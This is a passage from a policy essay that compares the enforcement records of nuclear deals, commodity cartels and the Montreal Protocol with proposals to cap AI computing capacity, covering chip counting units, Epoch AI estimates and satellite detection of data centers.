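Judging by the order of events, the inspectors were mostly not to blame. The United States left the deal while the IAEA was still finding that Iran kept to the caps. Iran then breached them openly, and the agency measured the breaches as they happened. Iran reduced the monitoring later still, and the bombing ended access to the main sites altogether. Verification collapsed because the deal had already collapsed. Iran makes a version of this argument in Najafi (2025), *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, which blames the attacks for the state of inspections. But Iran is choosing to keep inspectors out. As the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board in November 2026, there is no technical reason why they cannot return.

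The most serious weakness in verification was that inspections started from Iran's own declarations, so they could miss secret plants. The Congressional Research Service notes that the one-year breakout time assumed Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government had judged it more likely to use covert ones. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that Iran was enriching uranium secretly. That is encouraging, but it does not rule out secret enrichment after 2021, when inspectors were no longer counting centrifuge rotors. The IAEA also has unresolved questions about uranium traces, most of them from before the deal, at places Iran never declared.

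The test was also short. Inspectors had their full powers for about five years, and the United States kept its side of the deal for only about half of that time. Iran had strong reasons to comply while it hoped for trade and investment. The limits on its centrifuges would have begun to lift in 2026, and nobody can know how inspectors would have coped with a growing enrichment plant.

The Belfer Center set out what each side in Washington predicted in 2015. Supporters warned that if the United States rejected the deal, Iran would install more and better centrifuges with less monitoring. Opponents thought that sanctions would win a better deal and that fear of attack would keep Iran's advances small. After 2018 Iran did roughly what the supporters had warned of, and fear of attack did not stop it from enriching uranium to 60 percent. The opponents were right that other governments and companies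 would largely comply with American sanctions, but the pressure produced no stricter agreement before the bombing. In 2026 Iran promised to dilute its stock, but only after two rounds of war.

Opponents also wanted Iran to dismantle its surplus centrifuges instead of storing them, and later events partly support this objection. Storage preserved Iran's investment, but it also made leaving the agreement easier because Iran could return to a large program sooner. MIRI's draft would likewise leave the world's AI chips intact.

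Iran also learned to run advanced centrifuges while it was outside the limits, and this is harder to reverse. Inspectors can seal a centrifuge, but its engineers will still know how to build another. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* warned that this knowledge could soon make the one-year breakout time difficult or impossible to restore. State Department officials also expected a breakout time of less than a year even if Iran returned to every limit. If AI developers found better training methods during a lapse in a compute agreement, returning to the old ceiling would leave them closer than before to what it was meant to prevent.

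### North Korea's freeze

North Korea agreed to a much narrower limit in the Agreed Framework, a deal it signed with the United States in October 1994. It shut down its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon and halted work on two larger reactors. In return it was to receive two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year in the meantime. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the closed buildings and the spent fuel, which was kept in sealed cans.

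The freeze held at Yongbyon for eight years, but North Korea was secretly acquiring the means to enrich uranium, with help from Pakistan. The agreement put off full inspection of the country until the new reactors were well advanced, so the inspectors had no right to search elsewhere or to follow purchases of centrifuge parts. American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006.

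Politics played a part here too, since the promised reactors were years behind schedule and many in Congress had never liked the deal. But the Agreed Framework also had a gap that the Iranian deal did not, because inspectors at Yongbyon could truthfully report that the freeze was intact while North Korea pursued uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. MIRI's draft follows the Iranian model by including a chip register and monitors at chip factories.

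## Do production quotas survive cheating and outsiders?

Foreign governments monitored the limits on Iran and North Korea and used sanctions or trade to uphold them. Producers of oil, tin and coffee instead tried to limit one another, while countries outside their agreements could sell as much as they liked. The producers' record is most relevant to the article in MIRI's draft that would limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

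### Why each member gains by cheating

A quota raises prices by limiting supply, and the higher price gives each member a reason to sell more. Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day, and a country with a quota of 1 million secretly pumps another 200,000. It sells 20 percent more oil, but world supply grows by only 0.2 percent, so the price hardly moves. If every member does the same, the price drops and they are all worse off. According to a Macmillan economics textbook, the temptation to cheat grows as the quota raises profits.

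Fear of losing future profits can keep members from cheating. Economists study this with a repeated game, in which members face the same choice every period and can respond to what the others did. Suppose a member earns 100 per period while everyone keeps to the quota, 120 while it cheats, and 70 after the agreement collapses. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it puts on one unit of profit next period compared with one unit now. A government that is deep in debt or afraid of losing power has a low discount factor.

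If the others notice the cheating after one period and never cooperate again, the two choices are worth:

- Keeping to the quota: 100 + 100δ + 100δ² + … = 100 / (1 − δ)
- Cheating: 120 + 70δ + 70δ² + … = 120 + 70δ / (1 − δ)

Keeping to the quota is at least as good when

δ ≥ (120 − 100) / (120 − 70) = 0.4

If the others need two periods to notice, the cheater earns 120 twice before the collapse. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.4, so δ must be at least about 0.63. With a delay of four periods, δ must be at least about 0.8. Slow detection can therefore break an agreement even between fairly patient governments.

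The profits matter as much as the delay. If outsiders' sales cut the profit under the quota to 80 and the profit from cheating to 100, while the profit after a collapse stays at 70, δ must be at least 0.67 for the quota to hold. If someone can block most of the cheater's extra sales, so that cheating earns only 105 against 100 for compliance, a δ of 0.14 is enough.

The calculation assumes that the other members can always respond to cheating. A country that broke a compute cap and gained a permanent lead in AI would never face the collapse, so it would not comply, however patient it was.

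### Saudi Arabia and the collapse of 1986

OPEC, founded in 1960, first gave its members formal quotas in 1982, when it was already losing customers. Oil had become so expensive in the 1970s that world consumption fell by 10 percent between 1979 and 1983, and the high prices financed new fields in the North Sea, Mexico and Alaska. According to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, OPEC's share of the world market fell from half in 1973–74 to barely a quarter in 1985.

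Some members also pumped more than their quotas allowed. Saudi Arabia made up for them by cutting its own output, a role known as swing producer. Nigeria, Algeria and Iraq were among the members that took advantage of these cuts. According to World Oil, Saudi production fell from about 10 million barrels a day at the start of the 1980s to an average of 3.4 million in 1985. It reached a low of about 2 million that summer, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Saudi Arabia again key to global crude oil market outlook*.

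*The 1985-86 Oil Price Collapse and Afterwards* (Griffin and Neilson, 1994) found that Saudi Arabia stopped when its profits fell below what it could have earned with every member competing freely. In the example above, its 100 had fallen below 70, and at that point even the most patient government has no reason to keep to a quota. Saudi Arabia more than doubled its output to 6.2 million barrels a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Step Up Oil Output, Spark Market Free-for-All*. It also tied its crude price to the price of refined products, which guaranteed refiners a margin and shifted the risk of a falling price to Saudi Arabia. Other members followed, and crude fell to about $12 a barrel in the first half of 1986. Adjusted for inflation, that was close to its price before OPEC's first big increase in 1973, according to *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986).

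The price collapse also punished the overproducers. Griffin and Neilson think Saudi Arabia then adopted a tit-for-tat strategy, raising its own output when others cheated excessively. But a price war also hurts the country that starts it, so the threat is credible only against large breaches.

OPEC's founders modeled it on the Texas Railroad Commission, a state regulator that limited production from Texas oil wells for decades. Unlike OPEC, the commission could set limits that producers were legally bound to follow. In 1935 Congress also banned interstate shipments of oil pumped beyond state limits, so cheats had trouble finding buyers. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University judges that OPEC never stabilized prices as well as the United States and the large Western oil companies did.

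### How far members exceed their quotas

In a 2014 article, the political scientist Jeff Colgan compared OPEC's quotas with its members' monthly output from 1982 to 2009 and found that the organization as a whole had overproduced 96 percent of the time. On average, its nine principal members exceeded their quotas by 10 percent, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya produced in 2009.

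Overproduction alone does not prove that quotas are useless, because OPEC may set them low to allow for some cheating. Michael Levi made this point in a critique for the Council on Foreign Relations, and Colgan had acknowledged it. Levi was more persuaded by Colgan's finding that changes in quotas explained less than 2 percent of the month-to-month changes in output. Colgan also found that OPEC members did not extract their oil significantly more slowly than other producers, after allowing for differences such as oil reserves per person and investment risk. There was weak evidence that Saudi Arabia extracted its oil more slowly, and Levi stresses that Colgan does not deny Saudi Arabia's own power over the price.

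Colgan concludes that OPEC mainly brings its members diplomatic prestige. The Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank, also calls OPEC more a political club than an effective cartel. Some economists see more cooperation among members than these accounts suggest, though less than in a textbook cartel.

The strongest counterexample came after Colgan's data end. In 2016 OPEC joined with Russia and other producers to form OPEC+. When the pandemic cut demand in March 2020, Russia refused to make deeper cuts, and Saudi Arabia responded by raising its own output. Prices crashed, and in April the group agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day, about a tenth of world supply. Members carried out most of the cut. Some would have had to pump less anyway because demand had fallen and storage was filling up, but the episode closely followed the repeated-game logic, since the breakdown in cooperation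 was so costly that members returned to their quotas within weeks.

### Counting barrels and repaying them

OPEC judges compliance by averaging estimates from outside firms, which it calls secondary sources, rather than relying only on its members' own figures. These firms follow tankers and talk to traders and refiners. A government's own figure can differ from the one counted for compliance. Johnston (2026), in *OPEC+ Data Deck (November 2026)*, finds that the output Saudi Arabia declares is notably higher than its official "supply to market".

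The members still choose whose estimates to use. In 2019 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, found that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was pumping well above its quota. The UAE disputed the figures and the agency stood by them, according to Neil Atkinson, who worked there at the time (*The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit*, 2026). In 2022 OPEC+ stopped using IEA data. A compute agreement that let its members replace inspectors whose results they disliked would have the same weakness.

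Even so, outsiders usually spot large overproduction within a month or two. OPEC's main problem is that its members know who is cheating and do little about it. Ibrahim found that idle capacity was the main driver of cheating between 2000 and 2012, and that the cheating had no significant direct effect on world oil prices. That may help explain why other members tolerated it.

In 2020 OPEC+ introduced a milder penalty than a price war, called compensation cuts. A member that exceeds its quota promises to pump that much less in later months. In 2024 Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia published schedules for making up their excess. But the cuts depend on the same governments that overproduced. Kazakhstan pumped 1.86 million barrels a day in May 2026, 17 percent over its quota of 1.59 million, according to Petroleum Economist, which blames pressure on governments to protect their revenues.

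Kazakhstan's overproduction did not show in the group's totals. Petroleum Economist calculated that the eight OPEC members with quotas had a compliance rate of 142 percent that month, but only because the war with Iran had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Iraq was pumping 1.4 million barrels a day against a quota of 4.33 million because it could not export more. Inspectors of a compute cap could similarly misread chips left idle by a lack of electricity as evidence of restraint.

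### The UAE leaves and Iraq objects

Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, Kuwait, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Oman set output targets together for November 2026, according to Enerdata's *OPEC+ keeps November 2026 production targets unchanged amid supply disruptions* (2026). The UAE did not take part because it left both OPEC and OPEC+ on May 1, 2026.

The UAE's quota had become too small for its oil industry. The state oil company, Adnoc, had invested heavily and raised capacity to about 4.3 million barrels a day by the mid-2020s, and it planned to reach 5 million by the end of the decade. Atkinson recounts that a dispute with Saudi Arabia forced OPEC+ to adjourn a meeting in 2021, and that in 2024 the group offered the UAE another 300,000 barrels a day. *UAE quits OPEC in shock move amid energy turmoil* (Connor, 2026) reports that the energy ministry, in announcing the departure, cited a review of the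 country's "current and future capacity" and its national interest. Atkinson also mentions the two countries' rivalry over Sudan and Yemen and the UAE's closer ties with Washington, but the quota dispute had lasted for years.

The war made it less risky for the UAE to leave OPEC. The usual punishment was a price war, but Saudi Arabia could not easily have flooded the market while the fighting restricted its exports. In May it was pumping only 6.6 million barrels a day against a quota of 10.23 million. The IEA now expects the UAE to produce more than 5 million barrels a day in 2027, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. American government figures suggest that the UAE's departure could reduce OPEC's share of world crude output from 35 to 31 percent, according to Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%*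 (2026). The remaining members must now cut more to have the same effect on the price, and the UAE benefits from their cuts.

OPEC+ had hoped to settle such disputes with its first review of how much each member can produce, which was to set new baselines for the 2027 quotas. The review's preliminary figure for Iraq was 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq called this too low and wanted its quota raised from 4.4 million to 5.9 million. Kazakhstan also thought its own figure too low. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) report in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* that Iraq held up the assessment at the November 29 meeting. Delegates said that existing targets would continue through March, but the group's statement listed no quotas for 2027. The group put off the decision on baselines until June 6, 2027, unless market conditions allow an earlier one.

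The next day, three people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that Iraq was considering suspending its OPEC membership or leaving (Gulf Times, *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash*, 2026). Angola had already left in 2024 after a quota dispute. Iraq's oil ministry denied the report and called its position on the assessment "purely technical" (Ya Libnan, *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters*, 2026). But that position is hard to treat as purely technical, because Johnston considers the capacity figure that Iraq wants unreasonably high (*OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather*, 2026). Even Iraq's own figure for its current production differs from independent estimates by 900,000 barrels a day (Scott, *900,000 Bpd Data Gap Undermines Iraq's Push For A Bigger OPEC+ Production*, 2026).

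Any baseline for setting quotas gives members a bad incentive. Quotas based on capacity encourage members to drill wells they are not supposed to use, and quotas based on past output give members that cheated more than members that complied. A compute cap based on installed chips would involve the same choice.

Meanwhile, the quotas restrain few members. Jorge Leon of the energy research company Rystad expects OPEC+ to enter 2027 producing more than 2 million barrels a day less than its quotas allow, yet still oversupplying the market by 1.5 million (Al-Monitor, *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision*, 2026).

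### Tin: a price that outsiders could undercut

The International Tin Council tried to support the price of tin by buying the metal as well as limiting exports. From 1956 its members included producing and consuming countries. A manager in London bought tin for a stockpile when the price approached an agreed floor and sold it when the price approached a ceiling. When purchases could not hold up the price, producing members cut their exports.

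This worked reasonably well until the early 1980s, when demand fell. Aluminum was replacing tin-plated steel in drink cans, and tin's high price encouraged the switch. The council cut members' export allowances by almost 40 percent, but smugglers moved tin out of Southeast Asia. Brazil had never joined, and its output more than tripled between 1980 and 1985. The United States and Bolivia stayed out of the last agreement, which began in 1982, leaving fewer members to share the cost.

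The manager kept buying tin with borrowed money and contracts to take delivery later. On October 24, 1985, he told the London Metal Exchange that he could no longer pay, and the exchange suspended trading in tin. The price soon fell by about half, and mines closed in several countries. Banks and brokers claimed around £900 million, but British courts ruled that the member governments were not liable for the council's debts. The creditors settled for £182.5 million in 1990.

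Until its last few years, the tin agreement looked healthier than OPEC because the stockpile manager's buying supported the price and hid how far supply exceeded demand. If a compute agreement relied on a visible sign of success, such as the absence of new leading models, undeclared capacity could build up unnoticed in a similar way.

### Coffee: importers as enforcers

The International Coffee Agreement, which took effect in 1963, had a way to stop cheating that OPEC and the tin council lacked. Its members included nearly all coffee-exporting countries, the United States and most other large buyers.

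At first some exporters sold coffee above their quotas by declaring it for a non-member country and then diverting it to a member. In response, the members gave each exporting country stamps to match its quota. Exporters attached the stamps to the certificates that traveled with their coffee, and customs officers in importing member countries turned away shipments without valid ones. Producers could still grow more than their quotas allowed, but they had to store the surplus or sell it to non-members, often at a steep discount. In the repeated game, the stamps cut the profit from cheating without a price war.

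Importers were agreeing to pay more for their coffee. The American government accepted this largely because it feared, after the Cuban revolution, that poverty in coffee-growing countries would spread communism in Latin America. Members suspended the quotas when frosts or droughts in Brazil made coffee scarce and brought them back when prices fell.

By the late 1980s Washington was less worried about communism, and American buyers resented seeing non-members, including countries in the Soviet bloc, pay less for the same coffee. They also wanted more of the milder coffees from Central America and Colombia than the quotas allowed. The stamps still worked, but the importers had lost their reason to enforce them. Brazil refused to give up any of its roughly 30 percent share. The members suspended the quotas in July 1989, and within months the price had fallen by more than a third.

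### The Montreal Protocol: making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol has the best record of these agreements. Governments signed it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It capped production as well as consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. Because some chemicals destroy more ozone than others, the parties multiply the quantity of each by its ozone-depleting potential and add up the results, much as analysts convert different AI chips into H100-equivalents.

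The Montreal Protocol's first schedule froze the main CFCs at their 1986 level and then required cuts of 20 and then 50 percent. Governments later replaced it with a full phase-out, which wealthy countries had to complete by 1996. Every UN member state has since joined, and the parties have eliminated almost 99 percent of the chemicals the protocol controls.

Unlike OPEC, the protocol penalized outsiders. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993. The import ban later also covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to attract CFC manufacturers would therefore have lost its best customers, and each new party increased the trade it would lose. Non-parties that met the limits were exempt, so Taiwan, which could not join, kept its trade by adopting the controls.

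Developing countries got ten more years to comply, and from 1991 wealthier countries covered their extra costs through a fund. This answered the complaint that a freeze at 1986 levels would reward countries that had already industrialized.

Some producers still cheated. In the 1990s smugglers brought large quantities of CFCs into the United States, partly because factories in developing countries could still make them legally. Russia missed the 1996 deadline and closed its CFC plants only in 2000, with foreign money. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. They traced much of the rise to eastern China using air measurements from South Korea and Japan. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

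This detection was possible because CFCs stay in the air for decades and any laboratory with the right instruments can measure them. It still took about six years, but the illegal production ended and the agreement survived. A hidden AI training run leaves no comparable trace, and taking six years to discover one would be far too slow.

The Montreal Protocol's task was also easier because of conditions its drafters did not create. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support a phase-out because it expected to sell the replacements. Users wanted to keep food cold and did not care which chemical did it. The early replacements damaged the ozone layer much less, so substitution served the protocol's purpose. Many of them turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments added limits on those in 2016.

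### What separates the quotas that held

Detecting cheating mattered less in these cases than how it was punished. OPEC's members find out about one another's overproduction within a couple of months, far sooner than anyone noticed the Chinese CFC-11, yet OPEC has a much worse record of compliance than the Montreal Protocol. Its only strong punishment, a price war, also hurts the members who have complied, whereas customs officers who turned away unstamped coffee punished only the cheat.

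The agreements also differed in how they affected outsiders. When OPEC or the tin council raised prices, non-members such as Britain, Norway and Brazil could sell more at the higher price. This encouraged the competition that weakened the agreements. Under the Montreal Protocol, each new member left the remaining outsiders with fewer trading partners.

The coffee agreement's quotas depended on support from buyers, who could withdraw it. Once the United States no longer thought the higher price was worth paying, the exporters could not maintain the quotas alone. The Montreal Protocol has been more durable partly because its members wanted the limit itself, since ozone loss threatened them all.

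Baselines had to suit countries that expected to grow. Extra time and money kept developing countries in the Montreal Protocol, while OPEC's quotas lagged so far behind the UAE's investment that the UAE left. Coffee quotas lasted for decades even though many exporters disliked their shares, so a bad baseline does not always end an agreement, but it gives a member less to lose by leaving.

Four agreements are too few to show how much each feature contributed, especially since the Montreal Protocol had nearly all of them. A limit on AI chips would share some of its advantages. Chipmaking is more concentrated than CFC production was, and the companies that make advanced chips could refuse to supply countries that stayed out, as long as their governments wanted them to. But scarcity would make chips more valuable, which could attract smugglers and new producers, as it did with tin. And the most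 likely substitute for chips, better algorithms, would bring back the danger the limit was meant to prevent, unlike the early substitutes for CFCs.

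## Can computing capacity be counted and found?

Oil producers argue about baselines, but they agree on what a barrel is. Governments that wanted to cap AI chips would first have to agree on what to count, then establish how many chips exist and where they are.

### Choosing a unit

Negotiators could count chips, add up their speed in FLOP/s, add up their memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read data from its own memory), or measure the megawatts that data centers draw. These measures rank the same hardware differently, as Nvidia's published specifications for four of its chips show:

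| | H100 | H800 | H20 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, in trillions | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 | 4,500 |
| Speed relative to an H100 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Connection to other chips, gigabytes per second | 900 | 400 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Maximum power, watts | 700 | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |

Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 around American export rules. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then made versions for China, including the H800, with the same speed but slower connections, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. A year later the US government restricted speed itself, and Nvidia produced the H20, which does 15 percent as many operations per second as an H100 but reads its memory about a fifth faster.

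That makes the H20 better suited to inference than its speed suggests. A model writes its answer in short pieces and has to read its parameters from memory for each one, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. In *The H20 Problem*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, objected to a pending export of more than 1.3 million H20s to China. That shipment equals about 195,000 H100s in operations per second, but about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth.

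The usual compromise is to count computing capacity in H100-equivalents. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. This corrects for the difference between old and new chips but ignores memory, connections and idle time. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and connections.

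The count also depends on the number format used to rate the chips. Newer chips can work with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise and faster to process. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports to China or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether one rates Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, by their 4-bit or their 8-bit speed. Two governments could therefore agree on a ratio between their shares and still differ by more than a factor of two on what it meant.

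Counting chips is simpler but hides differences in quality. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, CSIS counted 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China, a ratio of about three to one, and found a wider gap in performance. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A limit on the number of chips would also encourage companies to buy the most powerful ones.

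Megawatts are the easiest measure for an outsider to check, because a large data center needs a large power connection. But computing power per megawatt keeps growing. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance per watt of leading AI systems rose by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, a limit in megawatts would allow about twice as much compute after two and a half years. OpenAI's power capacity grew roughly ninefold, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold.

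Treaty drafters could limit two things at once, such as processing speed and memory bandwidth, so that a chip like the H20 would count heavily under one of the limits. This could avoid some of the trouble that standard displacement caused the navies.

### How many chips there are

Nobody publishes a complete count of the world's AI chips, but Epoch AI estimates the number from company accounts. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia's revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion in its 2023 fiscal year to $102.3 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Epoch divides each quarter's revenue among chip types, using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales, and then uses estimated prices to work out how many chips were sold. Nvidia has also disclosed some shipment totals, which provide a check on these estimates. The figures for other companies are less reliable, and Epoch is least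 sure of Amazon's chips, for which it relies on indirect evidence.

*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published when Epoch first released the results, put total sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By April 2026 the figure was about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction that month to the breakdown by owner. Epoch had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a residual category called "Other", which inflated the overall total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. The error was about as large as ten data centers of 100,000 H100s each, the size of the world's largest in September 2024.

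The total is also growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The record for the largest single data center has doubled faster, every seven months, rising from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025 (Epoch AI). Sites differ greatly in capacity between countries. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

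An estimate that is off by a few percent is good enough to show who is ahead, but much less useful for detecting cheating, because a few percent of 20 million chips is hundreds of thousands.

### Following chips from the factory

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity, examine eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. They divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding chips already in circulation, and stopping the owners of monitored chips from breaking the rules. They then ask how each task changes as violations require less compute.

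Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking new chips the most manageable task today. Besides printed circuits, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make, and advanced packaging, which TSMC dominates. Inspectors at these few plants could follow every new chip from fabrication to installation, and governments could halt production at any plant that refused inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips in the next few years because such factories are too big and complicated. They do not assess whether China and Taiwan would let inspectors in.

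Sales records cover chips that have already left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch data that assign 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to known owners. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than chips, because the total is so close to Epoch's figure in that unit. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to unnamed Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

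Knowing who owns computing capacity is not enough to find it. Epoch has identified the buildings that hold only about 15 percent of the total, although it looked for just the biggest sites. Governments could learn much more than a research group because they can demand invoices. According to Astral Codex Ten, since January 2026 American rules have required chipmakers to check their customers and their customers' customers, and to have an outside laboratory confirm each chip's performance. The government introduced these rules so that it could allow some sales to China, but an agreement to cap computing capacity could use the same records.

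### Finding data centers from outside

A chip that left the factory before anyone tracked it has to be found, and the main clue is heat. Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the owner has to get rid of it outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what would be visible at three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What else looks like it |
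|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very little, since a building of 2,000 square meters rarely needs them |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-meter container | 43 percent of American commercial buildings have similar units |

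Satellite images can be used now without anyone's permission. Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but a government can close its airspace to them.

Power records have the same weakness and need the cooperation of electricity companies. Data centers draw a steady load day and night, which is unusual for a commercial building, but cryptocurrency mines do the same. American officials have identified 137 mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. Inspectors could visit all of those, but there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a site with 100 H100s.

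Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can usually detect a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. If the owner tries to hide a site, outsiders cannot rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They note that the 10,000 figure comes from a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The Institute for Progress has recommended that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' help.

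The 10,000 figure matters more for some proposals than for others. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Running at full speed, 1,000 H100s could finish such a run in 12 days, and the 100 that fit in a container could finish it in four months, or in about a year at a third of that speed. Satellites therefore cannot enforce MIRI's limit, and enforcement would depend almost entirely on the register of chips.

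Two other plans set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. One is by Andrea Miotti and his colleagues, and the other is by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Miotti's 2023 treaty text had proposed 10^24. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years for a run of 10^27 FLOP, so anyone who wanted to break the limit quickly would need a site that satellites could probably spot. But a higher limit allows much more capable AI. As algorithms improved, drafters would also have to lower the limit toward the sizes where detection fails.

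### Inspectors and signals from the chips

Once governments know where a data center is, counting its chips is fairly easy. Inspectors can walk the aisles, read serial numbers and install cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such inspection technically sufficient from the start when backed by MIRI's rule of switching off whatever inspectors cannot verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists proving that nothing else is hidden as one of the main difficulties. According to the report, verification is workable for some agreements if near-term research lowers the cost.

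*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 paper from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, provides the best statistical evidence on how governments arrange inspections. It analyzes 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the countries used their own officials to inspect each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members used an international organization's inspectors 47 percent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. These organizations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as governments that inspected each other.

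The third finding is relevant to the search for hidden sites. All ten clauses in which governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-party treaties. An agreement between the United States and China could copy them. A promise not to disguise cooling equipment would make satellite searches more reliable, and building a roof over the cooling towers would itself be a violation.

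Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the comparison with AI stumbles in three places:

- Dual use is harder to handle. Sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous.
- The inspectors would be hard to keep. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
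- AI changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work.

Sarin is a convenient example, but uranium also has civilian uses, and inspectors policed it with meters on the pipes. The first two difficulties also apply much less to a cap on the number of chips, because inspectors can count machines without judging what a model can do, and a government does not need a leading AI engineer to read serial numbers. The third difficulty remains, because the conversion table for new chips would need constant revision.

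Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organization that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services and send inspectors when something looked unusual. Inspections would start automatically, because governments have often been unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally. This would help find sites large enough to stand out in the data.

Chips could also record how they are used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes features that could record how much compute a job used and how many chips were connected to each other. The connection record would let inspectors check that nobody had joined small permitted groups of chips into a large cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) instead describes devices outside the chips that would record a coded fingerprint of all the data entering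 or leaving a data center. Both are proposals, and Alexander's forecast of how long such equipment will take is years shorter than the one Ansari cites. Chips already in use may never get such features, so inspectors would need other ways to monitor the 20 million or so H100-equivalents sold by early 2026.

The fear of spying that Daley describes extends to a simple count. A monitor who sees how many chips a country has, how they are connected and how busy they are would learn how quickly that country could mobilize its computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. Governments would have to accept revealing this to get a reliable count.

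### Where the 98.5 percent comes from

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A bases its estimate of how many existing chips governments could find on the size of the largest data centers and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The estimate is a forecast of what two cooperating governments could do, so nobody has tested it.

Public data suggest a less optimistic answer. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million H100-equivalents to remain untraced, which is about 5 percent of 20 million, compared with 300,000 at 1.5 percent. Governments with access to invoices should be able to trace more, although smuggled chips are the least likely to have accurate invoices.

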